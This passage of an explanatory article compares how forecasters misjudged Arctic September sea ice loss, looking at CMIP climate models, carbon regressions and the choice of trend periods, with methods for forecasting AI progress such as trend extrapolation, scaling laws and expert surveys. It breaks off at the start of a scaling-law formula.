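# Arctic sea ice loss, climate models and the extrapolation of AI trends

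## How sea ice and AI progress are forecast

Arctic sea ice, the frozen seawater that floats on the Arctic Ocean, spreads every winter and shrinks every summer. The area that survives the summer has nearly halved since continuous satellite measurement began in the late 1970s. Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated this decline. In *Arctic sea ice decline*, Stroeve, Holland and colleagues (2007) compared the observed record with simulations that modelling centres around the world had prepared for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. They found that September ice shrank about three times as fast between 1953 and 2006 as it did in the average simulation. Record lows followed in 2007 and 2012. Some researchers then extrapolated the recent pace of loss and wrongly predicted an ice-free summer before 2020.

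No such summer came. England, Polvani and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years*, found no statistically significant decline in September ice since 2005 and, with hindsight, called the predictions for 2020 "overly alarmist". The ice has not recovered either. The US National Snow and Ice Data Center, in *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026), put the 2026 minimum at 4.60 million square kilometres, level with 2008, 2010 and 2025. The 20 lowest minimums in the satellite record all fall in the last 20 years. So the ice dropped to a lower level and has stayed roughly there, while greenhouse gases have kept accumulating.

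People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) use similar methods. They extend measured trends, fit formulas that link performance to computing power, or ask experts what they expect. The more closely these methods resemble the sea ice methods that failed, the more likely they are to produce the same errors. The climate studies described here do not discuss AI, so all comparisons between the two fields are inferred from how the forecasts work, and some of the comparisons are poor.

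### Why September

Satellite microwave sensors can tell ice from open water through cloud and in darkness. Analysts divide the polar region into grid cells and estimate the fraction of each cell that ice covers. Sea ice extent is the total area of all cells with at least 15% ice, so a cell of 100 square kilometres with 40% ice adds the full 100 to the extent. Some studies instead use sea ice area, which counts only the ice within cells above the threshold, so the same cell would add 40. England and colleagues ran their analysis on both measures and reached the same main results.

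Arctic sea ice reaches its yearly minimum in September, at the end of the melt season, and the long-term trend is also clearest then. In the early stages of warming, the ocean still freezes over in winter, though with thinner ice, so the March maximum changes little. Stroeve and colleagues estimated the observed loss between 1979 and 2006 at about 9% per decade for September and 3% for March. Natural fluctuations can easily hide a trend as small as the one in March.

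September is also when the Arctic would first become ice-free, and the forecast of that event attracts the most attention. By convention, researchers call the Arctic ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometres of ice is left, because they expect some to remain along the northern coasts after the open ocean has cleared. The record low, in September 2012, was 3.41 million square kilometres, according to England (2025), *Why the recent slowdown in Arctic sea ice loss is only temporary*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief. Extent does not measure thickness, and ice can thin for years before its edge retreats much.

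### What a coupled climate model computes

A coupled climate model simulates the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice together, each affecting the others. *Climate models* (Voldoire, 2024) explains how modellers build one. They treat the air and the sea as fluids and divide both into cells, typically about 100 kilometres across. For each cell, the computer stores the average temperature, wind and humidity of the air, or the average temperature, current and salinity of the water. It advances in steps of a few tens of minutes. At each step it solves equations for the conservation of momentum, mass and energy, and an equation of state that relates properties such as pressure, temperature and density. The ocean and atmosphere exchange heat, water and momentum at least once per simulated day. The sea ice exchanges heat, water and salt with the ocean and interacts with the air above. It drifts with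 winds and currents, so it piles up in some places and thins out in others.

Climate models calculate ice loss from outside influences on the climate, above all greenhouse gas concentrations, but also aerosols (fine airborne particles), land use, volcanic eruptions and sunlight. Modellers do not set the rate of ice loss themselves. For future decades, they take the human influences from economists' scenarios.

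A climate model with cells 100 kilometres wide misses many smaller features. Voldoire gives the example of the Rhône valley in France, which is too narrow to show up at that scale, so the model has no Mistral, the strong wind that blows down the valley. Modellers can leave out the Mistral, but they have to account for clouds, which also form at scales far below the grid and change how much heat every cell gains and loses. They represent such processes with parameterisations, formulas drawn from observations that estimate the net effect of a small process on the cell's averages. The same formula normally applies everywhere on the globe.

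Sea ice needs this treatment too. One cell of Arctic ocean may hold open water, thin new ice and ridges several metres thick, all of which grow and melt at different rates. CICE, a sea ice model that several climate centres use, sorts the ice in each cell into thickness categories, five by default. The CICE Consortium's documentation, *Ice thickness distribution*, gives the boundaries as 0.64, 1.39, 2.47 and 4.57 metres. They are closer together for thin ice because the properties of the pack depend especially on how much thin ice it contains. Most of the models in the 2007 comparison had no such scheme. Observations also leave some parameters uncertain, and modellers may adjust these within a plausible range after assembling the whole model, so a climate model includes some curve-fitting within the limits of physical law.

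### What an ensemble is for

The climate system is chaotic. If modellers run the same model twice with the same greenhouse gases and slightly different starting states, the two runs soon have different storms, and over decades they pass through different phases of slow ocean fluctuations. A set of such runs is an ensemble, and it lets researchers split a trend in two. Write the ice trend in one run as

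T = F + V

where F is the forced response, the part that outside drivers such as greenhouse gases cause, and V is internal variability, the fluctuations that the climate system produces by itself. All runs of one model under the same drivers share the same F. V differs from run to run, and it can speed up the loss or slow it down. In an average over many runs the V terms largely cancel, which leaves an estimate of F, and the scatter of the runs around that average indicates how large V can be.

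Because the real Arctic has only one history, England and colleagues stress that the observed record should resemble a single member of the ensemble, with a forced trend plus one draw of internal variability. The effect of that variability can be large. They describe an early experiment in which Jennifer Kay and colleagues ran one model six times over 1979 to 2005, with the same rise in greenhouse gases each time. Two of the six runs showed no statistically significant September trend.

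Many ensembles combine different models instead. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) runs the world's climate models on common inputs. The 2007 comparison used its third generation, CMIP3, which was followed by CMIP5 and CMIP6. Voldoire counts 64 models from 31 teams in CMIP6. Each model has its own F, so the scatter reflects both internal variability and differences among the models. The average is therefore not the forced response of any one model, and it estimates the true forced response only if the models' errors happen to cancel out.

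### Ice forecasts without a climate model

One can also forecast the ice from the observed record alone. The crudest way is to fit a line to September ice against the calendar year and extend it. Diebold and Rudebusch (2023), in *Climate Models Underestimate the Sensitivity of Arctic Sea Ice to Carbon Emissions*, call this a "black-box" time trend. The two economists fit the ice to its driver instead, meaning the input that pushes the forecast quantity:

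ICE = α + β × CARBON + ε

Here ICE is sea ice area in a given year, CARBON is humanity's total carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions up to that year, α sets the average level, and ε is the part of ICE that the line doesn't explain. The slope β is the sensitivity, the change in the forecast quantity per unit of its driver. For September between 1979 and 2019, they estimate a loss of about 2.9 square metres of ice per tonne of CO2. The line accounts for 83% of the year-to-year variation in the ice. They also tested for a curve and for a break around 2000, and found no sign of either.

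Setting ICE to 1 million square kilometres and solving for CARBON gives 2,287 billion tonnes, against 1,648 billion emitted by 2019. Two standard emissions scenarios reach that total in 2032 and 2034, which are the forecast dates. The 2026 minimum makes both look early. The method still has an advantage over the calendar trend, because its forecast would change if emissions fell sharply.

Researchers disagree about whether to relate sea ice loss to temperature or to cumulative emissions. Rosenblum and Eisenman (2017), in *Sea ice trends in climate models only accurate in runs with biased global warming*, relate ice to global mean temperature, which gives a sensitivity per degree of warming. Dirk Notz and Julienne Stroeve had proposed that ice responds directly to cumulative emissions and that its link with temperature is a by-product. Rosenblum and Eisenman found that, in 30 runs of a single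 model with identical emissions, the runs that happened to warm more also tended to lose more ice, which emissions alone cannot explain, at least within the model.

### Three ways of forecasting AI

AI forecasts need a measure of progress, such as benchmark scores or time horizons. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Scores usually cannot exceed 100%, just as the amount of sea ice cannot fall below zero, so a rising straight-line trend in scores must eventually fail. An AI model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. It has no built-in upper limit, but testers can measure long time horizons only if they have long enough tasks.

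The simplest way to forecast AI progress is to plot a measure of it against each AI model's release date, fit a line and extend it. This is equivalent to the calendar trend in sea ice forecasting. For time horizons, the vertical axis is normally logarithmic, so steady doubling appears as a straight line and the forecast depends on two fitted numbers, a starting level and a doubling time. The method needs no theory of why AI improves, but it assumes that spending, chip supply and research effort will keep growing as they did during the years of the fit, which forecasters can easily assume without noticing.

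Other forecasters start from the driver, which for AI means computing power and research effort. A scaling law is a fitted formula relating an AI model's error to its size, training data and computing power. Forecasters project how much computing power developers will have in a given year, then use a scaling law or a broader model built around computing power to estimate the expected performance. Because algorithms also improve, many of these forecasts use effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain in algorithms' efficiency. If developers use ten times as much computing power on algorithms that need a third as much for the same result, effective compute grows thirtyfold. Like the carbon regression, this approach combines a fitted response with an assumed path for the driver, and either can be wrong. It also needs a further relationship to get from error to useful work,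 because the error in a scaling law is usually error on the training task, which for a language model is predicting the next piece of text.

The remaining approach is to collect human judgements. Organisers survey AI researchers, run tournaments that reward accurate forecasters, or pool estimates posted on forecasting platforms. They usually report a median and a range. Participants may have extended a trend, used a scaling law or relied on a general impression, and readers can seldom tell which from the pooled figure.

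### How the parts correspond

| Part | Sea ice | AI progress | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast quantity | September ice extent or area | Capability, as a benchmark score or time horizon | Ice keeps the same unit for decades. Testers choose the AI tasks and replace them as models master them. |
| Driver | Cumulative CO2 emissions or global warming | Effective compute | Emissions and temperature have records independent of the ice. Analysts infer the gain from algorithms partly from AI performance itself. |
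| Sensitivity | Ice lost per tonne of CO2 or per degree | Gain per tenfold increase in effective compute | Each added tonne has removed about the same area of ice. Each further gain in AI takes a multiple of the compute behind the last one. |
| Ensemble | Runs of one model, or of many models | A collection of forecasts from different people or methods | Nobody can rerun the history of AI from a different starting state. |

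The last row is the loosest comparison. A spread of expert forecasts measures how much the experts disagree, so it is more like a multi-model ensemble than repeated runs of one model. It does not directly estimate how differently AI progress might have gone with the same spending and ideas.

The main difference between the fields is that climate models rest on conservation laws, while most AI forecasts are fitted curves. This makes AI forecasts more like a regression of sea ice on carbon emissions or calendar year than like a coupled climate model. Melting a tonne of ice will take the same heat in 2050 as it did in 1980, whatever happens to the climate in between. No comparable law fixes how much capability a tenfold increase in compute produces, and the gain can change when developers change how they train their models. Researchers have proposed explanations for why scaling laws look so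 regular, but forecasters mostly use them as fits. The carbon regression has somewhat more physical support, since Notz and Stroeve offered a simple energy-balance argument for why the line should be straight. Physical limits do enter AI forecasts through compute, because electricity and chip production cap how much of it developers can install.

The climate models obey conservation laws but were still inaccurate about September ice. A model can balance energy in every grid cell yet melt the ice at the wrong speed, because that speed also depends on clouds, ocean mixing and thin ice, which the models approximate or leave out.

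## The gap between simulated and observed ice loss

Since 2007, researchers have measured the models' error in September ice several times, with newer models and longer records. At first they found that the models simulated ice loss that was too slow, but for the past two decades, most models have simulated faster loss than was observed.

### The 2007 comparison

Stroeve and colleagues (2007) began with 18 CMIP3 models and kept the 13 whose average September ice extent for 1953 to 1995 was within 20% of the observed average. A model could pass this screening and still lose ice at the wrong rate. For the observations, the researchers joined the satellite data, which begin in 1979, to an older record that combines early satellite images with ship and aircraft reports.

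Between 1953 and 2006, observed September sea ice shrank by 7.8% per decade, compared with 2.5% in the average across models. Individual runs are a fairer comparison because, like the real record, they include natural fluctuations, but none lost ice as fast as the real Arctic. The steepest decline, in a run of the American model CCSM3, was 5.4% per decade.

The gap was smaller for 1979 to 2006, the years with better data. Observed ice loss was 9.1% per decade, while the models averaged 4.3%. Five of 29 runs had trends comparable to the observations, all from two models, CCSM3 and the UK Met Office's HadGEM1. Such matches were partly luck, since CCSM3's runs ranged from 2.7% to 10.8% per decade with the same greenhouse gas levels.

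Stroeve and colleagues also checked whether a few very low years at the end of the record explained the mismatch. They ended the comparison in 2001 and still found an observed loss of 6.9% per decade, against 2.2% in the average model and 4.3% in the steepest run.

They concluded that summer ice was about 30 years ahead of the average model. In other words, the average model would not fall to the extent of the mid-2000s until the mid-2030s. The lead follows from two quantities:

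lead in years = excess of simulated over observed ice ÷ simulated loss per year

The average CMIP3 model lost about 0.35 million square kilometres of ice per decade between 1979 and 2011. At that rate, if observed ice loss is 30 years ahead of the model, the model has roughly 1 million square kilometres too much ice. If the model had lost ice at the observed rate of 0.84 million square kilometres per decade, the same excess would have been a lead of only about 12 years. Statements that AI is some number of years ahead of a forecast rely on the same conversion, so the same error gives a longer lead when the forecast rate of progress is slower.

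The 2007 comparison left two explanations open. The Arctic might have gone through a rare natural episode that a small set of runs would be unlikely to reproduce, or the models might respond too weakly to greenhouse gases. Stroeve and colleagues estimated the share of the observed loss caused by outside drivers by dividing the average simulated trend by the observed one. This gave 33% for 1953 to 2006 and 47% for 1979 to 2006, and a second method gave 38% and 57%. The calculation assumes the models' average response to outside drivers is correct, so it attributes the rest of the loss to natural variation. If the models respond too weakly, as the researchers suspected, outside drivers caused a larger share.

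### Newer models came closer

*Trends in Arctic sea ice extent from CMIP5, CMIP3 and observations* (Stroeve, Kattsov and colleagues, 2012) repeated the comparison with 56 runs from 20 CMIP5 models. The average simulated loss for 1979 to 2011 was 0.50 million square kilometres per decade, more than CMIP3's 0.35 million but still well short of the observed 0.84 million.

They also tested each run separately with the statistic

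d = (M − O) / √(s_M² + s_O²)

where M is the run's trend, O is the observed trend, and s_M and s_O are the standard errors of the two. A d far from zero means that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The standard errors need a correction, because a year with little ice tends to follow another such year, so neighbouring years aren't independent evidence. Stroeve and colleagues replaced the number of years n with n(1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between one year's departure from the trend line and the next year's. For the observed ice, r was 0.4 over 1953 to 2011 and 0.1 over 1979 to 2011. By this formula the 59 years of the long record count as about 25 independent years, and the 33 satellite years count as 27. The extra quarter-century of older data therefore adds nothing to the effective sample.

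By this test, 64% of the CMIP5 runs differed significantly from the observed trend for 1979 to 2011, compared with 85% of the CMIP3 runs. Noisy runs pass the test more easily because they have large standard errors. When the researchers considered only the uncertainty in the observed trend, 46 of the 56 CMIP5 runs (82%) had trends more than two standard errors from the observed one.

CMIP5 matched the past better than CMIP3, but among models with a realistic past extent, projections for the rest of the century were about as widely spread in both. One CMIP5 run was nearly ice-free by 2016, while the average across models stayed above 1 million square kilometres until 2100. The estimated forced share of the observed ice loss between 1979 and 2011 was about 40% with CMIP3 and 60% with CMIP5. Rosenblum and Eisenman attributed the faster loss in CMIP5 to volcanic eruptions, so it isn't clear that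 better ice physics produced it.

In *Arctic Sea Ice in CMIP6* (2020), Notz, Dörr and colleagues compared simulated and observed ice area instead of extent, because extent depends on the size of the grid cells. A finer grid would count much of a large, sparsely covered cell as open water. They took one run from each of 40 models for 1979 to 2014 and calculated the ice area lost per tonne of CO2. The observed loss was 2.73 square metres per tonne. They set a plausible range of 1.37 square metres either side of that figure to allow for internal variability and disagreement among satellite products, and 28 of the 40 models fell inside it. The range is wide enough to include a model that loses only half as much ice per tonne as the real Arctic. Ten of the 40 CMIP6 models lost more ice per tonne than observed, compared with 3 of 40 in CMIP5, so the models no longer nearly all erred in the same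 direction.

The models did much worse at simulating the ice lost per degree of global warming. Only 11 of 40 CMIP6 models fell within the plausible range, compared with 9 of 40 in CMIP5 and none in CMIP3. Many of the models with a realistic ice loss simulated too much global warming. Notz and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement in CMIP6 came from better physics and how much from revised inputs.

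Diebold and Rudebusch doubt that there was much improvement. They fitted their carbon regression to single runs of 29 CMIP6 models and plotted each model's intercept and slope beside the observed pair for 1979 to 2019. The scatter looked much like the one for CMIP5. The two groups differ partly because Notz and colleagues emphasized the ensemble average, which did move closer to the observations, and the number of models within a broad range. Diebold and Rudebusch looked at the individual models, many of which were still far from the observed values. An average can improve because a few models now overshoot, and the number of models that overshot on the CO2 measure rose from 3 to 10.

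Some of the progress was in the Barents Sea, north of Norway and western Russia, where *The Arctic surface climate in CMIP6* (2019) describes a much smaller error in the amount of ice and a closer fit to its decline. CMIP6 models also simulated faster loss across the Arctic than CMIP5 models did between 2000 and 2040, a period that includes the years when the real loss slowed.

The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2025), in *Predicted Arctic sea ice trends over time*, compared all three generations of models with observations up to 2024, weighting every run equally. Between 1979 and 2024, observed September ice extent fell by 11% per decade, compared with 4.5% in the average CMIP3 run and 8% in the average CMIP5 run. For CMIP6, Schmidt had only ice area, which fell by 11% per decade in the average run and 13% in observations. The CMIP6 figure equals the observed rate of loss for extent, but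 the like-for-like comparison is with area, where the models fall short by 2 percentage points.

Schmidt called the CMIP3 projections "terrible". He found no single fix that explained the later improvement, which he attributed to gradual improvements in the models' physics, resolution and inputs. The CMIP3 projections date from about 2003 or 2004, before most of the rapid ice loss, so comparing them with that loss tests their forecasting skill. The developers of CMIP6 worked until 2017 or 2018 and knew about the older models' mismatch with observations, so their models' good fit to earlier decades is weaker evidence of forecasting skill.

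### The ice after 2007

The 2007 comparison appeared in May, and the ice reached a record low that September. The next record low, in September 2012, still stands. England and colleagues found that over the 20 years from 2005 to 2024, the ice shrank by 0.35 million square kilometres per decade in one satellite product and 0.29 million in another. Neither trend differs significantly from zero. Both are four to five times smaller than the steepest 20-year trend on record, from 1993 to 2012, which implies a loss of about 1.4 million square kilometres per decade in that period.

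England and colleagues found the slowdown in every month of the year, not only in September. They also looked at ice volume, which scientists estimate with a model that takes in observations, because the satellite record of thickness is shorter than that of extent. Between 2010 and 2024 the estimated volume fell at about a seventh of its average rate since 1979. Thinning under a stable ice edge therefore does not seem to explain the pause in extent.

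The following two years fit the same pattern. Thoman (2026), in *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum*, found no significant trend in the yearly minimum since 2007. In 15 of those 20 years it was between 4.1 and 4.8 million square kilometres. The 2026 minimum of 4.60 million was within that range, and NSIDC ranks it as tied for tenth lowest. According to NSIDC's *"Stranger Things" in the 2026 Arctic* (2026), the summer of 2026 was cool and stormy over the Arctic Ocean even though global air temperatures were at or near record highs. One such summer is weak evidence about the trend, but it shows that the ice may follow global temperature only loosely in a single year.

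Trends also differ by region, though the total is nearly flat. In the seas north of Siberia, the minimum fell steeply during the first two decades of the century and has recovered slightly in the past six years. North of Alaska and the Bering Strait, it has been flat for about 15 years, while on the Atlantic side it has declined since the 1990s. Thoman suggests that geography explains part of the slowdown. Most of the ice at lower latitudes now melts by early September, and what remains lies largely north of 76°N, where the season of strong sunshine is much shorter. England and colleagues give internal variability the larger role. If Thoman is right, some of the slowdown could continue even after the natural fluctuations change.

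### How the choice of years changes the verdict

The table compares the average simulated loss with the observed loss over seven periods. The sources use different units, so the fourth column gives the simulated loss as a percentage of the observed loss. A figure below 100% means the models underestimated the loss.

| Years | Observed loss per decade | Average simulated loss per decade | Simulated as share of observed | Source |
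|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–2006 | 7.8% | CMIP3: 2.5% | 33% | Stroeve and colleagues (2007) |
| 1979–2006 | 9.1% | CMIP3: 4.3% | 47% | Stroeve and colleagues (2007) |
| 1995–2006 | 17.9% | CMIP3: 6.6% | 37% | Stroeve and colleagues (2007) |
| 1953–2011 | 0.44 million km² | CMIP3: 0.22; CMIP5: 0.27 | 50%; 61% | Stroeve and colleagues (2012) |
| 1979–2011 | 0.84 million km² | CMIP3: 0.35; CMIP5: 0.50 | 42%; 60% | Stroeve and colleagues (2012) |
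| 1979–2024 | 11% (area: 13%) | CMIP3: 4.5%; CMIP5: 8%; CMIP6 (area): 11% | 41%; 73%; 85% | Schmidt |
| 2005–2024 | 0.29 or 0.35 million km² | Faster than observed in over 85% of models | Mostly above 100% | England and colleagues |

In the last row, most models lose more ice than was observed, the opposite of the other rows. The row compares each model's forced loss, averaged over at least ten runs, with a single observed record that also contains natural fluctuations. The 2007 comparison of averages had the same weakness. If the gap from 1953 to 2006 proved that the models respond too weakly, the gap from 2005 to 2024 would prove that most of them respond too strongly.

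How well a single model matches observations also depends on the period. Between 1953 and 2006, HadGEM1 simulated a loss of 4.9% per decade, well short of the observed 7.8%. In the same run, the loss from 1979 was 9.0% per decade, almost exactly the observed 9.1%, and the loss from 1995 was 9.7%, about half of the observed 17.9%.

The arithmetic of a fitted line explains much of this instability. The usual least-squares slope is

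slope = Σ (t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ (t − t̄)²

where t is the year, y is that year's ice, and t̄ and ȳ are their averages over the period. Each year's ice counts in proportion to its distance from the middle of the period, so the first and last years have the most influence. A period that ends in 2012 gives the record low the greatest possible weight and steepens the decline. The middle of 2005 to 2024 falls between 2014 and 2015, so the lows of 2007 and 2012 both sit in the earlier half and flatten the line.

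Extrapolations of sea ice loss depend heavily on the period used to calculate the rate. At the 1993 to 2012 rate, the ice would have gone from its 2012 low to the ice-free threshold in about 17 years. At the 2005 to 2024 rate, it would take a century or more to reach that threshold from the 2026 level.

Poor data distort a trend most when they fall at the ends of the period, and the record from 1953 has its poorest data at the start. For their later comparison, Stroeve and colleagues adjusted the older observations to agree with the satellite record in the years when the two overlap. This lowered the early extents and reduced the observed loss for 1953 to 2011 from 0.67 to 0.44 million square kilometres per decade. The observed loss was then twice the 0.22 million simulated by CMIP3, instead of three times. The original comparison joined the two records by an older method, so part of its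 threefold gap came from the observations.

Fitted AI trends have the same vulnerability, but their weakest data are the most recent rather than the earliest. When forecasters fit a doubling time to AI time horizons, the newest models strongly influence the slope. These models are also the hardest to measure, because there are too few long tasks to test them on. Revising the test suite could therefore change the doubling time much as revising the ice record changed the trend from 1953. An error of the same size for a model in the middle of the fit would hardly change the slope.

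CMIP3 underestimates the ice loss whichever years one picks. In every row that includes it, the simulated loss is at most half of the observed loss, even after the slowdown. CMIP5 seems to improve, from 60% of the observed loss to 73%, when the period ends in 2024 instead of 2011, partly because the observed loss slowed. CMIP3's share did not rise with the slowdown. Schmidt attributes its shortfall mainly to the models themselves, citing grids too coarse to capture the movement of the ice, oversimplified sea ice physics, and errors in the simulated Arctic Ocean.

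## Processes and feedbacks the models left out

Schmidt attributes the poor CMIP3 projections to several faults. Other researchers have studied single processes, usually by running the same climate model with and without each one. Most of the candidate processes change either how much sunlight the Arctic absorbs or how thick the ice is when summer begins, so their effect depends on the feedback between ice and sunlight.

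### The ice-albedo feedback

Albedo is the fraction of sunlight that a surface reflects. In the British climate model HadGEM3, snow reflects 96% of visible light, bare ice 78% and a deep pool of meltwater 27%. Open sea reflects even less.

Massonnet (2018) describes how the feedback works. In spring, some snow melts early or some ice retreats, and the surface darkens. The darker surface absorbs more sunlight, which warms the ice, water and air. The ice then melts faster from above and below, which darkens the surface further. By the end of summer, this process has melted more ice than the original warming would have alone.

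In autumn, open water counteracts the ice loss by giving up heat quickly to the cold air. New ice forms late, so it is thin and carries little snow, and thin ice grows faster because it conducts heat from the ocean to the air more easily. Researchers call this the growth-thickness feedback. In *Recovery mechanisms of Arctic summer sea ice*, Tietsche, Notz and colleagues (2011) removed all the summer ice in a climate model and let the simulation continue. The ice extent typically recovered within two years, and they concluded that a tipping point in summer ice is unlikely this century.

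Bitz (2008), in *Some aspects of uncertainty in predicting sea ice thinning*, measured the albedo feedback by switching it off. The experiment used the American model CCSM3 with a simplified ocean and doubled CO2 from 355 to 710 parts per million (ppm). In one pair of runs the albedo could change freely. In the other, Bitz fixed it to its average seasonal cycle, so that melting ice no longer darkened the surface. The gain G compares the two:

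G = Δh / Δh₀ = 1 / (1 − f)

Here Δh is the thinning with the feedback and Δh₀ is the thinning without it. The feedback factor f is the share of each round of thinning that returns as further thinning. The rounds add up to 1 + f + f² + …, which equals 1/(1 − f) as long as f is below 1. As f approaches 1, the total grows without limit.

Bitz found that the albedo feedback added about 26% to the thinning, which corresponds to an f of 0.21. If f were anywhere between 0 and 0.42, the gain would range only from 1 to about 1.7. Bitz therefore concluded that the feedback was too weak to explain why CMIP3 models disagreed so much about future thinning. Differences in their starting thickness mattered more. In the late 20th century, the average ice north of 70°N was less than 1 metre thick in some models and more than 3 metres in others, and the thick ice thinned faster because the growth-thickness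 feedback slows its thinning least. The estimate of f comes from one model and concerns thickness, not September extent. The gain was larger than average near the summer ice edge, which determines the extent.

### What the ice models lacked

Many older models gave all the ice in a grid cell a single thickness. Suppose that half the ice in a cell is 0.5 metres thick and the other half 3.5 metres, an average of 2 metres. If summer melts 1 metre everywhere, half the cell becomes open water and absorbs sunlight for the rest of the season. A model with uniform 2-metre ice would keep the whole cell covered. It would therefore underestimate the albedo feedback, but it would also underestimate regrowth in winter. Heat escapes through ice roughly in inverse proportion to thickness, so the mixed cell loses heat more than twice as fast as the uniform one.

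Holland, Bitz and colleagues, in *Influence of the Sea Ice Thickness Distribution on Polar Climate in CCSM3*, found that including a range of ice thicknesses made the ice grow faster and end up thicker. With the range included, doubling CO2 also changed the albedo more in regions with similar ice thickness, which suggests a stronger albedo feedback. Because the range of thicknesses strengthens some feedbacks that speed up the loss and alters others that slow it, leaving it out does not necessarily make a model's ice loss too slow.

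The evidence across models is mixed too. Stroeve and colleagues noted in 2007 that the two models closest to the satellite record both represented a range of ice thicknesses. Massonnet later sorted 44 CMIP5 models into four groups by the complexity of their sea ice physics, and found no obvious link between complexity and how efficiently a model's ice melted or regrew. Average ice thickness was clearly linked to this efficiency, and a toy model of a single column of ice reproduced the link. In models with thinner ice, the same loss of volume exposed more open water. The missing range of thicknesses is a defect, but probably not the main reason for the models' slow ice loss.

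#### Melt ponds

Ponds of meltwater can cover up to 60% of the ice in summer, and the ice under them melts two to three times as fast as bare ice. Most climate models do not represent ponds explicitly and instead lower the albedo of the ice slightly as its surface approaches 0°C. In *The Significance of the Melt-Pond Scheme in a CMIP6 Global Climate Model*, Diamond, Schroeder and colleagues found that 14 of 125 CMIP6 configurations had a detailed scheme, which calculates where the water gathers, drains and refreezes.

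Researchers ran the climate model HadGEM3 with a detailed melt-pond scheme and with a simple one. Under pre-industrial conditions the results were almost the same, with a September ice extent of 7.2 million square kilometres for the detailed scheme and 7.3 million for the simple one. They then held greenhouse gases and other human influences at 2014 levels for more than a century, which approximates the climate of the coming decades. The detailed scheme produced an ice-free September in 35% of years, and the simple scheme never did. The difference began with thin ice. In the detailed scheme, ponds covered it almost completely by early summer. The simple scheme lowered the visible albedo of bare ice from 0.78 to no lower than 0.71, and did so later in the season. Testing the two schemes in a cold climate with thick ice would not have revealed how much they would differ in a warm one.

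Even the detailed schemes put ponds in the wrong places. *Regional Discrepancies in Arctic Melt Pond Distribution of CMIP6 Models and CESM2-LE* (Smith, Cardinale and Petty, 2026) compared six models that calculate ponds with satellite data for 2017 to 2025. In July the total pond area was about right, but only because too many ponds in the central Arctic offset too few near the edges. In June, the models with the type of scheme that HadGEM3 uses had far too many ponds. Diamond and colleagues traced much of the extra melt to early ponds, so the 35% may be too high. However, Smith and colleagues also found that ponds in most of the models were too weakly linked to the September minimum. Ponds clearly matter in a warm Arctic, but it isn't clear how much of the past shortfall they explain.

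#### Falling snow and longwave radiation

Clouds and snowflakes reflect sunlight, which cools the surface, and emit longwave (infrared) radiation, which warms it. Most CMIP5 models calculated these effects for the ice suspended in clouds but not for falling snow. Li, Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Potential faster Arctic sea ice retreat triggered by snowflakes' greenhouse effect*, ran one model with and without the effects of falling snow while CO2 rose by 1% a year. September became ice-free at about 550 ppm of CO2 with these effects and 680 ppm without them. The increase from the 2017 level was almost twice as large without them. The snow sent an extra 11 watts of longwave radiation per square metre to the surface on average, which made the interior ice about 30 centimetres thinner from the start.

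This result did not carry over to other models. Of 25 CMIP5 models, the seven with snow effects did lose sea ice faster than the 18 without, but largely because two of the seven lost it extremely early. Falling snow did not cause that early loss. The two models had too little ice in their clouds, which let in too much sunlight. Li and colleagues also pointed out that modellers who added snow effects might adjust other processes in a way that cancelled them.

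In 2016, Notz and Stroeve proposed that the models simulated too small a *rise* in longwave radiation as CO2 accumulated. They estimated an observed loss of 3.0 square metres of September ice per tonne of CO2, compared with an average of 1.75 in CMIP5 models. Their argument starts from the energy balance at the ice edge:

ΔF_SW (1 − α) = −ΔF_other

The left side is the change in absorbed sunlight, where F_SW is incoming sunlight and α is the albedo. F_other is the remaining energy that reaches the surface, mostly longwave radiation. When extra CO2 increases F_other, the ice edge has to absorb less sunlight to stay in balance, so it moves north to where the sun is weaker. On a sphere, the area north of a latitude changes almost in proportion to the sunlight there. Each tonne of CO2 therefore removes about the same area of ice, as long as each tonne adds about the same amount of longwave radiation.

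If that explanation is right, a model with too small an increase in longwave radiation will lose too little ice. Notz and Stroeve found that the increase in longwave radiation and the loss of ice were strongly correlated across the CMIP5 models. Part of the correlation in the Arctic may arise because ice loss warms and moistens the air, which raises longwave radiation. But the correlation also appeared in global averages, where this effect is small. Comparing the simulated increase with the real one would test the explanation directly, but the measurements are too uncertain.

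#### Heat from the ocean

Warm currents carry heat into the Arctic, and in 2007 Stroeve and colleagues listed poorly simulated ocean circulation among the models' weaknesses. Notz and Stroeve gave ocean heat a minor role because they could explain the linear relationship between sea ice and emissions without it. But Aylmer, Ferreira and Feltham, in *Impact of ocean heat transport on sea ice*, found that differences between models in Arctic ice loss depend strongly on how much heat their oceans transport. *Arctic warming model insights and challenges* reports that ocean heat transport varies widely among CMIP6 models, and that the models tend to underestimate the net energy flowing into the Arctic.

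These findings can all be true, because a process may explain why models differ from one another without explaining why, on average, they simulate ice loss that is too slow. An underestimated energy inflow would slow the simulated loss, but it would explain the models' overly weak trend only if the simulated inflow also grew too slowly.

#### Why the cause is still open

Diebold and Rudebusch considered melt ponds, longwave radiation and ocean heat as competing explanations for why the models lose too little ice, and judged that much uncertainty remained. Natural variability is another possible explanation, but Horvat (2021), in *Marginal ice zone fraction benchmarks sea ice and climate model skill*, found that it cannot account for how little ice the models lose per degree of warming.

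Improvements are hard to interpret as well, because a model can lose ice faster just by warming faster. In Horvat's collection of simulations, the amount of global warming explained about two-thirds of the variation in September ice trends. Horvat therefore suggests judging a model's sea ice physics by the share of the ice cover that is loose, broken ice near the edge, because in September that share depends very little on global warming.

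### The scaling law and its revision

A scaling law doesn't simulate any processes. Its constants reflect the combined effect of everything the developers did in the training runs used for the fit. The fit cannot show what would happen if they changed something they had done the same way in every run.

The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

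L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

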